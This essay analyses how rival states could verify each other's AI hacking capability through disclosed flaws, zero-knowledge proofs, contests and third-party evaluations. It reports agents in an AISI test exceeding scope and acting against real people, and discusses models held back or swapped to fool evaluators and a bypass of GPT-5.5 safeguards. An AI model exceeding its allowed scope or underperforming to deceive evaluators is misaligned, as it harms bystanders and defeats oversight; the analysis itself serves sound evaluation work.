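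B also has to ask whether the flaws are in software like its own. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models do best on the popular open-source code they saw in training, and are probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and custom-built financial software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could still use the model to work faster. So a long list of Linux and browser flaws gives B good reason to worry about its office networks, but is much weaker evidence of a threat to its power stations.

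A large number of flaws is better evidence of automation than any single flaw. One skilled researcher could find an impressive flaw, but thousands found across hundreds of projects within a year suggest that a machine is doing most of the searching. A large state could still fake this. If a human analyst found one flaw a week, about a hundred analysts could match the 5,087 in a year, and an intelligence agency could add flaws it had been saving. Whether people or a model found the flaws might not matter to B if it only wants to know whether A can find many of them, but it would matter if B wanted to know how quickly A could double its output, since a state can run more copies of a model much sooner than it can train another hundred analysts.

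This evidence supports only a loose lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic notes that human review limits the number of disclosures, so the total partly measures how fast the firms work. A state can also leave out the best flaws it has found if it wants to keep them.

### Breaking ciphers in public

Some discoveries are easier to publish because no one has to patch anything first. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that Mythos Preview had developed against cryptographic algorithms, neither of which threatened any system in use.

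The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message comes from its claimed sender. HAWK was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that earlier researchers knew would allow an attack if anyone could find it efficiently. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended.

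Anthropic released a paper and code that carries out the attack. The Hacker News (2026) could not find an independent reproduction when it first looked on 29 July. Later that day, HAWK's designers confirmed the main result and withdrew their scheme from the competition. B could give the designers' judgement a lot of weight, because they had a strong reason to look for a mistake.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn its safety margin. The previous attack of this type on seven rounds had to try 256 values at one stage. Mythos Preview found a calculation that gives the same answer for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The calculation takes longer, but with some other improvements the whole attack is 200 to 800 times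 faster. It still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can run it, and checking it means checking the mathematics. Two Anthropic researchers, who are not specialists in cryptography, took nearly a month to become confident that the method was right.

These results show more about the model's part in the work than the ledger does, but B would still have to trust Anthropic's account. Each cost about $100,000. For HAWK, the human operator was not an expert in that kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For AES, the model at first responded that no improvement was possible. A researcher repeatedly prompted it to look for something new, and it eventually produced a billion tokens. Anthropic published those prompts and the part of the model's reasoning where the key idea appears. But a state's code-breaking agency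 could take an attack that its own mathematicians found years earlier and publish it as the work of a model.

Other companies have announced mathematical results that can be checked in the same way. Anthropic's post mentions that Google researchers used Gemini to settle several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that OpenAI researchers used GPT to resolve another. A correct proof of an Erdős problem is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but B would learn little from it about whether the model could attack a network.

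A can also demonstrate an attack on a cipher without revealing how it works, which it usually can't do with a software flaw. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can recover the key of a version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that uses 13 of the full 24 rounds, and that the attack runs on a desktop computer. B could pick a secret key at random, encrypt messages that A chooses and send back the results. If A replied with the key, B would know that A could break the cipher but not how. But if B relied on the cipher, it would stop using it, and A would lose its advantage even though its method stayed secret.

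### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can let A convince B that a program has a flaw without showing B the input that triggers it. The main public work comes from SIEVE, a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) announced the first demonstrations. One team, led by the company Galois, took about eight minutes to prove that a tool for preparing Game Boy Advance images had a flaw. Another, from the company Trail of Bits, proved that it could open a smart lock by exploiting the small processor inside, without showing how.

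*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) extended the Galois work to much larger programs. A and B start with the same program and agree on the type of flaw. The Cheesecloth tool translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary processor, and then into a circuit, a very large collection of logical operations. The circuit takes a secret input, such as a malicious image file, and accepts it only if every step of the program's run on that input followed the program's rules and the flaw occurred along the way. A and B then exchange messages until B is convinced that A knows an input the circuit accepts, without B ever seeing that input.

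The circuit also has to stop A from faking a flaw. Programs request blocks of memory as they run, and Cheesecloth lets A choose where the blocks go so that a real error will show up. If A could make two blocks overlap, even a correct program would seem to corrupt its memory. So Cheesecloth restricts the blocks to fixed regions that can't overlap, and the circuit rejects any run in which A hands out the same region twice without freeing it.

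Proving that a program leaks secrets takes extra care, because ordinary leak detectors are designed to accept false alarms rather than miss a leak. For example, many would flag a function that reads a password but returns "true" whatever the password is, even though its output reveals nothing. Cheesecloth reports a leak only when it can follow secret data as the program copies it, unchanged, to someone who should not have it. It therefore misses some real leaks, but B can rely on the ones it reports.

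Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on three flaws that were already public. The proof for the flaw in the Game Boy tool covered about 5,000 steps of the program and took 2 minutes 42 seconds. The proof for a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, covered 79,000 steps and took 1 hour 10 minutes and 10 gigabytes of messages between the two sides. The longest proof, at 1.3 million steps, was for Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from servers using OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Cuéllar and colleagues report that it took 23 hours 41 minutes and 203 gigabytes in one place, and about 37 hours and 460 gigabytes in another.

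A modern processor runs 1.3 million simple steps in about a thousandth of a second. At the faster of the two Heartbleed rates, proving a billion steps, or about a second of normal running, would take around two years. Many serious attacks run for longer than a second. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* says that directly checking 10 trillion steps would take tens or even hundreds of years, and describes work on condensing them.

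### Could A show an exploit and keep it?

The proof keeps secret the input that triggers the flaw, but B still learns which program has the flaw, what type it is and roughly how many steps it takes to reach. In the Heartbleed case, B would also learn the maximum length of the malicious request and that the secret data moved only by copying. B would not learn that the flaw was in the code for "heartbeat" messages, which computers use to check that a connection is still open.

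This may be enough for a rival with a capable model of its own. B could run its model on every file in the program to look for that type of flaw. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which is little for a state that knows there is a flaw to find. B could also disconnect the program or replace it. Even rebuilding the software with different settings might work, since Carlini and colleagues note that this would probably break the details of some of their exploits. A proof about secret military software would be worse for A, because it would reveal that A had a copy.

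A could give away less by proving that it knew of a flaw in one of a hundred programs without saying which. B would have a hundred programs to search, but would also know less about what A could attack. Cuéllar and colleagues point to an earlier technique that handles statements of this kind efficiently, although its developers tested it on fragments of at most 50 lines of code.

Proving that an input triggers a flaw also doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit it. The Game Boy proof showed that a bad image could write 12 bytes in the wrong place, which would not by itself give anyone control of a computer. The smart-lock proof came closer to showing exploitation, because it showed that the attack opened the lock. Neither type of proof shows whether a human or a model found the flaw. To show that a model found it, A would also have to prove something about the model's computation, which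 is vastly larger than a run of OpenSSL.

Ordinary commitments may serve A better if it can wait. A could publish a hash of every exploit it builds, keep the exploits secret, and reveal each one only after someone else has found and fixed the flaw it uses. If B patched a flaw and A then revealed a working exploit for it that A had hashed two years earlier, B would know that A had been able to attack it for those two years. B would also have to assume that some of the unopened hashes were for exploits that still worked. A would lose almost nothing it could still use, although B might search its old records for signs that A had used the revealed exploit.

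## What do public competitions prove?

When A discloses flaws, it chooses which to publish, how much to spend finding them and what to say about failed attempts. In a contest, an organiser makes most of those choices. The organiser writes tasks the entrants have not seen, sets the time and budget, keeps score and records failures as well as successes. If a system does well in such a contest without human help, that is better evidence for a lower bound on its abilities than a list of flaws its owner selected.

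### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team and staff of the company that organised the contest. They had access to the full records but also an interest in the contest's reputation.

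The organisers made 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that no language model could have seen them in training. In 16 challenges the systems had to search a whole project for flaws. In the other 32 they received code changes, as if a developer had just submitted them, and had to check whether the changes introduced a flaw.

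A system earned one or two points for proving a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The organisers could check this by running the program. A patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program earned three to six points. Systems could also earn points for judging warnings from other tools and for correctly grouping their findings about the same flaw. Late submissions earned less, and teams that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score.

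The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later put these totals at 25 and 12. A suspicious rival might find the real flaws more convincing than the planted ones, because the organiser didn't know about them and so couldn't have leaked the answers.

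DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, and that each successful submission cost about $152. One flaw could produce several successful submissions, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw, but several teams often paid to find the same one.

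DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal that teams could compete in the final only if they agreed to release their systems. All seven have since done so. Outsiders can now inspect the code and try it on new software, which is a stronger check than reading a scoreboard. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a follow-up programme paid the finalists to examine important software, and that they had used their systems to find another 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

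### Why the scores are a poor measure of ability

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the last team, Lacrosse, scored 9.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. Lacrosse's system stopped working when its central scheduling computer ran out of memory. Two other teams did worse after a challenge built on Wireshark, a network analysis tool that took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Even the winning system failed on every challenge from one Java project without reporting an error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low score could mean a lack of ability, an outage or a poor strategy, and that it's impossible to tell which from the records.

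They also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by using fuzzing, an older technique that needs no language model and feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Under laboratory conditions, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. But six of the seven teams each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, including some that required inputs in a complicated format. Those flaws are better evidence of what language models added than the headline figure of 54.

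If A had entered the final, B could have relied on A's successes but learned little from A's failures. B would also have learned nothing about whether A's system could take over a computer, because entrants could score with an input that merely crashed a program.

### How AI entrants did in 2026

Capture-the-flag contests come closer to testing an attack. In each task, the entrant has to break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of text, the flag. AI entrants' results vary widely with the contest and with how much people helped them.

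An AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the July 2026 final of Codegate, a large South Korean contest (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). Human teams also had AI help, and the same report credits the winners' success partly to how they combined several AI models. Smaller contests have been easier for AI to win. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an agent, built on a general-purpose commercial model, that won a Florida State University contest in November 2025 with 215 points to the best human team's 205. The paper claims only that the result shows such a win is feasible, because one contest is too little for a statistical comparison.

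In many events, people and AI work together. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box used AI agents. The company told ITPro that its findings do not establish that AI made those teams better (*Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, 2026). Its NeuroGrid event in November 2025 gave a cleaner comparison by setting human-only teams and AI teams the same 36 challenges. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. But people oversaw the AI teams' work even at NeuroGrid, according to *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security, 2026).

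At Pwn2Own, contestants attack real, fully updated products through previously unknown flaws, under a time limit, and the makers get 90 days to fix the flaws before the details come out. At the Berlin event in May 2026, contestants demonstrated 47 such flaws and won $1,298,250. OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) also records seven failed attempts, all of which ran out of time. The winner, the Taiwanese company DEVCORE, says in *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026) that AI helped it find its Microsoft Exchange flaw within a week, but that it used no AI for its attack on the Edge browser. B would have to take DEVCORE's word for both, because the judges see only the finished attack and not the research behind it. A Pwn2Own win is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do, for the same reason a disclosed vulnerability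 is.

Tenzai, an Israeli company, topped the third-quarter ranking on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations pay people who report flaws in their systems. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes a three-month race to find holes in live networks belonging to government agencies, banks and airlines. Tenzai said it had used GLM 5.2, one of Z.ai's open-weight models, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. Live networks make this more realistic than a puzzle, but a ranking of this kind does not require entrants to have the same targets or the same budget.

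China has its own contests. Media OutReach Newswire's *Hong Kong hosts 40 teams for AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026) describes a final in August in which AI agents attacked and defended. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a mainland body, helped organise it. Of the 40 finalists, 20 came from the mainland, 18 from Hong Kong and two from elsewhere. 中国网信杂志's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026) counts 290 entrants in total. China has also held national trials of AI for cyber defence with 251 teams from 151 organisations, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*. American officials would have as much reason to doubt a score from an organiser tied to the Chinese state as Chinese officials would to doubt one from DARPA.

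### From a contest to a state

None of these entrants was a secret government programme. Team Atlanta brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, and about 94 per cent of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a team's result is hard to attribute to any one state. Tenzai's is harder still, because an Israeli company achieved it with Chinese weights that anyone can download. B could conclude that A can do at least as much with the same model, but B and everyone else can use that model too. Public contests mostly raise every state's estimate of what is possible and reveal little about what A has and B lacks, which is the private information that matters in Fearon's account of war.

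A state with a secret model can decline to compete, and B learns nothing from its absence. It would probably have to stay out of a contest like DARPA's, since few secret programmes could agree to publish their systems. The publication rule makes DARPA's results easy to check, but it also keeps out the entrants B most wants to know about.

A could also enter and hold back, for example by using an older model, a poor scaffold or less time than the rules allow. Time alone can make a large difference. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent of that name, reports that the agent was 22nd of 8,129 teams after three hours of one contest, but it played for only those three hours and finished 859th. The scaffold matters in live contests as well as on benchmarks. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 came 335th in a July 2025 event with one scaffold and 535th with another.

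Human help is hard to rule out even when the rules forbid it. DARPA's finalists ran their systems on cloud infrastructure they managed themselves, and they chose which activity logs to send to the organisers. People can also help before the competition starts. Five of the seven teams loaded their systems with collections of useful inputs gathered from public sources. This was legitimate, but a state could hide its analysts' best unpublished exploits in such a collection so that the model appeared to discover them. The organiser can protect against this by planting flaws and keeping them secret until the competition starts.

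Most contests also test only a small part of an attack. A long intrusion like the one on the 32-step range requires a model to move through a network, while a typical contest task ends with a flag or a crash. The target usually doesn't respond to the attack either. In CyberArena, a test by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, two AI agents attacked each other's services while defending their own. The test ran 466 matches, over three rounds of 20 minutes. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the 40 tasks when nobody defended the target. On the same 30 tasks, their success rates fell to 52, 37 and 35 per cent by the third round of the matches, because opponents had patched their services.

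In one of those matches, GPT-5.6 Sol captured its opponent's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it waited to fix all three together, deployed the patch after 18.9 minutes, and never captured a flag. An ordinary contest would have credited both models with finding the flaw.

Tasks also become less useful as tests once they are public. DARPA's planted flaws were new in 2025, but they are due to be released with the rest of the contest's data, so later models may train on the answers. CyberArena took 14 of its tasks from old contests and 26 from publicly known flaws, so some of the models it tested may have seen the solutions. One remedy is to generate new tasks for each test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how the company A Security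 used a program to build web applications with planted flaws and working defences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run, and it could not have memorised them because the applications were new.

### What a contest between rivals would need

A and B could write the tasks together, each supplying half and keeping its half sealed until the start. B would then know that A had not seen B's tasks in advance. If A's model did much better on A's tasks than on B's, B could suspect a leak and count only its own half. A would need protection too, because B could write impossible tasks to make A look weak. For each task, CyberArena required proof that an attack worked on the flawed version of the software and failed on the repaired one. B could deposit the same kind of proof, sealed, with each task and open it after the contest.

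Both sides would also need to agree on what counts as equal compute. DARPA gave each team the same budget in dollars, which worked because they all bought from the same suppliers. States with their own chips and models have no common set of prices. Giving each side the same number of tokens would favour the state with the larger model, since each of its tokens takes more computing to produce. Equal chip-hours on an agreed type of chip would be fairer. If A wanted only to prove a lower bound on what its model can do, it could use as much computing as it liked, but B would need to know how much to judge how often A could repeat the attack.

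Observers from both states would have to watch the machines and keep complete logs. The machines running the model would also need to be connected only to the contest network, because a cable to the outside could let a hundred analysts help without being seen by observers in the room. Rehearsals would help teams find faults. DARPA's finalists had three unscored rounds for this, but several systems still broke down in the final, so the rules should allow a restart after a crash that the observers agree was accidental.

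Before anyone opened the tasks, A would publish a hash of its whole entry, including the scaffold and any stored inputs. The observers would then have to confirm that the machine was running that entry, which is difficult if A won't let them read the files.

The states could also have their models fight each other, as in CyberArena. Its scores are relative, like chess ratings, so they bear directly on who would win. But a match exposes more than a set of tasks does. In one CyberArena match, the defending agent wrote a program to record network traffic, and B's model could do the same to study A's attacks. A would probably prefer planted flaws in simulated systems, but its model might still find real ones by accident, as DARPA's finalists did. The states would have to agree in advance whether real flaws go to the software's maintainers or stay with the state that found them.

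## Whose test results would a rival believe?

A contest between rivals puts observers from both states in a room with each other's machines. State A could avoid that by letting an outside evaluator test its model and report the result to State B. B would rely on the evaluator's account instead of A's, so it would want to know whom the evaluator answers to and how much of the test the evaluator controlled.

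### Who controls each part of a test

In a third-party evaluation, a developer gives the evaluator access to a particular version of a model. The weights normally stay on the developer's computers, and the evaluator exchanges text with the model over a network. The evaluator chooses the tasks, builds the scaffold, sets the number of attempts and the token budget, scores the attempts and writes the report.

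AISI had this kind of control over Zero Energy, its hardest range. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. According to Help Net Security, their goal was to recover the hash of the main administrator's password in the simulated company's research division. Success in such a task is easy to score because a stolen hash either matches the real one or doesn't.

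Failures are harder to interpret than successes. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same part. If B saw only the score, it might wrongly conclude that its power stations were safe.

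The evaluator has to take the developer's word for which version of the model it is testing. Constantin reports that AISI had access for four days in November to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. AISI could study the replies it received over a connection, but it could not tell from them which weights had produced them.

The evaluator also depends on the developer to switch off the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers, including training the model to behave safely and separate programs that monitor its activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. An evaluator would notice an outright refusal, but might miss a filter that made the answers slightly worse. Such a filter could make an upper bound on the model's ability much too low. It wouldn't matter if A wanted to prove only a lower bound, since a success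 with the filter on is still a success.

Even cooperative developers sometimes give testers a faulty version. The Decoder reports that AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI had deployed was misconfigured.

Developers also decide how long the evaluator has with a model. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a member of the institute says it often gets only a short window before release. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came only from the benchmark of Chrome flaws, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. A state offering its secret model for testing could set much tighter terms than these companies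 did, and B would need to see the terms along with the result.

### What ten attempts can show

AISI usually tests each leading model on the 32-step range only ten times, so luck can affect the results. The table gives the main results on both ranges, with the interval of underlying success rates consistent with each.

| Model | Range | Reported | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 32-step | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
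| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 32-step | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32-step | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Best model before Kimi K3 | 32-step | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Kimi K3 | 32-step | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

To calculate the intervals, suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of finishing on every attempt and that the attempts don't affect each other. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is then C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. For 3 successes in 10, the interval starts at 6.7 per cent, because a model with that success rate would succeed 3 or more times in only 2.5 per cent of such sets of 10. It ends at 65.2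 per cent, because a model with that success rate would succeed 3 or fewer times in only 2.5 per cent of them.

Even the bottom of that interval is worrying for a lower bound. A model that finishes 6.7 per cent of its attempts has about an even chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. But A could not count on getting ten attempts against a real network, because a failed one might alert its defenders.

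Ten attempts are too few to compare two models of similar strength reliably. Mythos Preview went from 3 successes to 6 between versions, but two equally good models with nine successes in total would split them at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. AISI had better evidence of improvement from Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's first result on the 32-step range as 2 of 10, and AISI later reported 3 of 10, but B shouldn't draw any conclusion from that difference.

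Larger gaps are easier to detect. If Kimi K3 and the best earlier model were equally good, they would split their eight successes as unevenly as 7 to 1 only about 2 per cent of the time. The average number of steps completed also helps, because it counts progress made in failed attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

More attempts would narrow the interval. With 30 successes in 100, it would run from 21 to 40 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168, so a hundred would cost about $17,000. Time is a bigger constraint. The median attempt took 15.4 hours, so an evaluator with four days would have to run many copies of the range at once.

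Running more attempts would not correct an error that affects every attempt. Because of the router fault on Zero Energy, both Astra models started every run further inside the network than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. A perfect score in twelve runs is therefore good evidence about that network but weaker evidence about the harder one AISI meant to build. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

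An evaluator also has to decide which attempts count. Mathur explains that GPT-6 Astra's score leaves out a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the bottom of the interval would have fallen from 72 to 62 per cent. That makes little difference here, but a dishonest evaluator could blame every failure on a fault and discard the run. A and B should agree before the test how to count interrupted runs, and the evaluator should report every run it starts.

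### The owner's institute and its allies

A's government institute would be the easiest choice for A. Its staff can get security clearance, A can give them deep access, and no foreigner needs to see the model. But B would have little reason to believe them, because the institute answers to the government whose claim it is supposed to check. Its report would add little to an announcement by A, and on Fearon's argument, B learns nothing from such an announcement if A loses nothing by making it.

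A rival might take such a report more seriously if its findings did not suit the tester's government. CAISI, the American institute, has tested several Chinese models. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. It also judged the model only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Officials in Beijing could point out that these conclusions suit Washington.

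Chinese officials could verify CAISI's figures for the Chinese model, Kimi K3, for themselves, but not the size of the American lead. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days of the joint assessment by CAISI and AISI, and the exploit benchmark is public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat that test. It could not repeat the comparison with American models in the same way, because their developers keep the weights secret and the public versions have safeguards on, whereas CAISI and AISI tested them with safeguards off.

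An ally's institute is more independent of A. AISI is the best example, because it tests American models before release and publishes results that embarrass their developers, such as the hole in GPT-5.5's safeguards. It has also published its own mistakes, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

Beijing may see little difference between London and Washington. The two governments share intelligence, and the NCSC, which reviewed Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. Britain might also gain from an exaggerated result if it would deter a common rival. Adding other friendly institutes wouldn't remove this objection. AISI says it agreed in May 2026 to share research and testing practices with its Australian counterpart, but B might see both as members of one alliance.

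B could check whether the ally acts on its own results. After the Zero Energy tests, the NCSC told British organisations to patch flaws within hours and to review any risk assessment dating from 2025 or earlier. Help Net Security also quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying the newest models could "perhaps likely" break into some British company networks unaided. If Britain had invented the result, British companies would be spending money on a threat their government knew to be false. Britain could still be lying, since most of the advice makes sense anyway, but B would have some evidence besides AISI's word.

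### Neutral states and private testers

B might find an evaluator from a neutral state easier to believe. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it has good relations with both the United States and China and has its own AI safety institute. The institute belongs to an international network of government institutes that have tested the same models in joint exercises to compare their methods. This gives Singapore experience, but the network had no Chinese member when it was founded in 2024, so belonging to it might make Singapore look less neutral to China.

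Competence is a harder problem. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy with outside help, and still missed one network fault. A neutral institute would need a range at least as demanding and enough skill to notice when a model had cheated. If it borrowed AISI's ranges, B would have to trust Britain again, and A might already have trained its model on them. Both rivals would also have to worry about espionage, because a small state that held login details for one great power's secret model would be an obvious target for the other's spies.

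Private companies already have much of the expertise. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on three sets of hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges use real systems and far outnumber AISI's ranges, so one odd task affects the result less.

But Irregular did this work with OpenAI, and B would ask who paid for it and who could end the arrangement. A testing company that depends on developers for access has a reason to avoid offending them. Its home government may also be able to compel it to share what it learns. The rivals could reduce the first problem by paying a fixed fee in advance through a common fund, so that neither could punish the company for its findings. The risk of government compulsion would remain wherever the company had its offices.

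Evaluators of any nationality also need to keep the model contained. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The test began on 25 July, according to OpenAI, and AISI identified 19 events in which models exceeded the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

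AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluation work, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing after the same incidents.

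Between rivals, an accident like this could be far more serious. If A's model escaped from a neutral evaluator's range and broke into a network in B, B would have to decide whether A had attacked it. The safest response is to cut the test off from the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But that also removes tools and information that a real attacker could use, so the result may understate what the model can do. It would still be valid as a lower bound on the model's capability, but might not be valid as an upper bound.

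### Embedded evaluators, joint teams and guests

Most evaluators see a model only for the few days of a test. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for longer, so they could see new versions appear and notice if the company submitted an old one for testing. Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same. For B, the value of such a promise depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whether they can publish without permission.

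Long access also creates problems. Evaluators who share an office with the developers may come to adopt their views. If B helped to choose the evaluators, A would worry that they might overhear training methods or see plans for the next model during ordinary working days. A company can limit this with locked rooms and separate accounts, but each restriction also makes it easier to hide a model from the evaluators.

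A joint team would keep either state's staff from writing the report alone. UK AISI and CAISI worked together on Kimi K3, but both institutes are on the same side of the rivalry. To convince B, the team would need members B had chosen, who could add tasks, inspect the logs and publish a dissent. A would also want some power over the team, since B's members could make A's model look weak by setting poor tasks or a bad scaffold. If the members disagreed, a short statement of what they all saw would be more useful than a compromise score.

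B could also send its own staff to A's test site as guests. B could then trust the evaluators, who would be the people most motivated to find a trick. They could bring tasks that A had never seen and change them during the test.

A would find these guests the hardest to accept. A visitor who read the full record of a run could bring the model's techniques back to B. B could also train its own model on the records of successful attacks, which can be long, since the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. If A showed the guests only whether the model reached the goal, they would be less likely to spot a human operator or a faulty task. B would have secrets to protect too, because its tasks might reveal which of its networks it considered vulnerable. Double-blind arrangements, which keep some information from each side, can ease this conflict between checking results and protecting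 secrets.

No evaluator is best for every claim. A neutral team using tasks sealed by B may be enough to establish a lower bound on the model's capabilities, but checking an upper bound requires longer and deeper access. B trusts its own staff most to do this, but they are the evaluators A would least like to give that access.

### The model at the other end of the connection

Even an evaluator that B trusts completely has to know that it is testing the right model. Otherwise it could honestly report an accurate score for the wrong system. To look strong, A could connect the evaluator to a larger model that is too expensive to use in practice, or have human experts secretly help. A could also make itself look weak by supplying an older checkpoint under the new one's name.

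OpenAI said in July that, in its own testing, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor a smaller model in the same family could carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. AISI later found that Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The two findings support each other, although neither can prove that Sol is incapable. But both depend on OpenAI, which ran the first test and supplied the model for the second. Trusting OpenAI is reasonable here because it also sells Sol to the public, and users might notice if the public version were much stronger than the one tested. Nobody outside A uses its secret model, so a rival could not make that comparison.

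Hiring a second evaluator wouldn't tell B whether A supplied the right model. Suppose B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an evaluator is honest and competent, and an 80 per cent chance that A supplied the right model. If these are independent, B can be 72 per cent confident that the result describes A's model. A second evaluator, just as reliable and independent of the first, would raise the chance that at least one of them is honest and competent to 99 per cent. But if both reported the same result, B's confidence would rise only to about 79 per cent, and more evaluators could not raise it above 80 per cent, because they would all be testing whatever A gave them.

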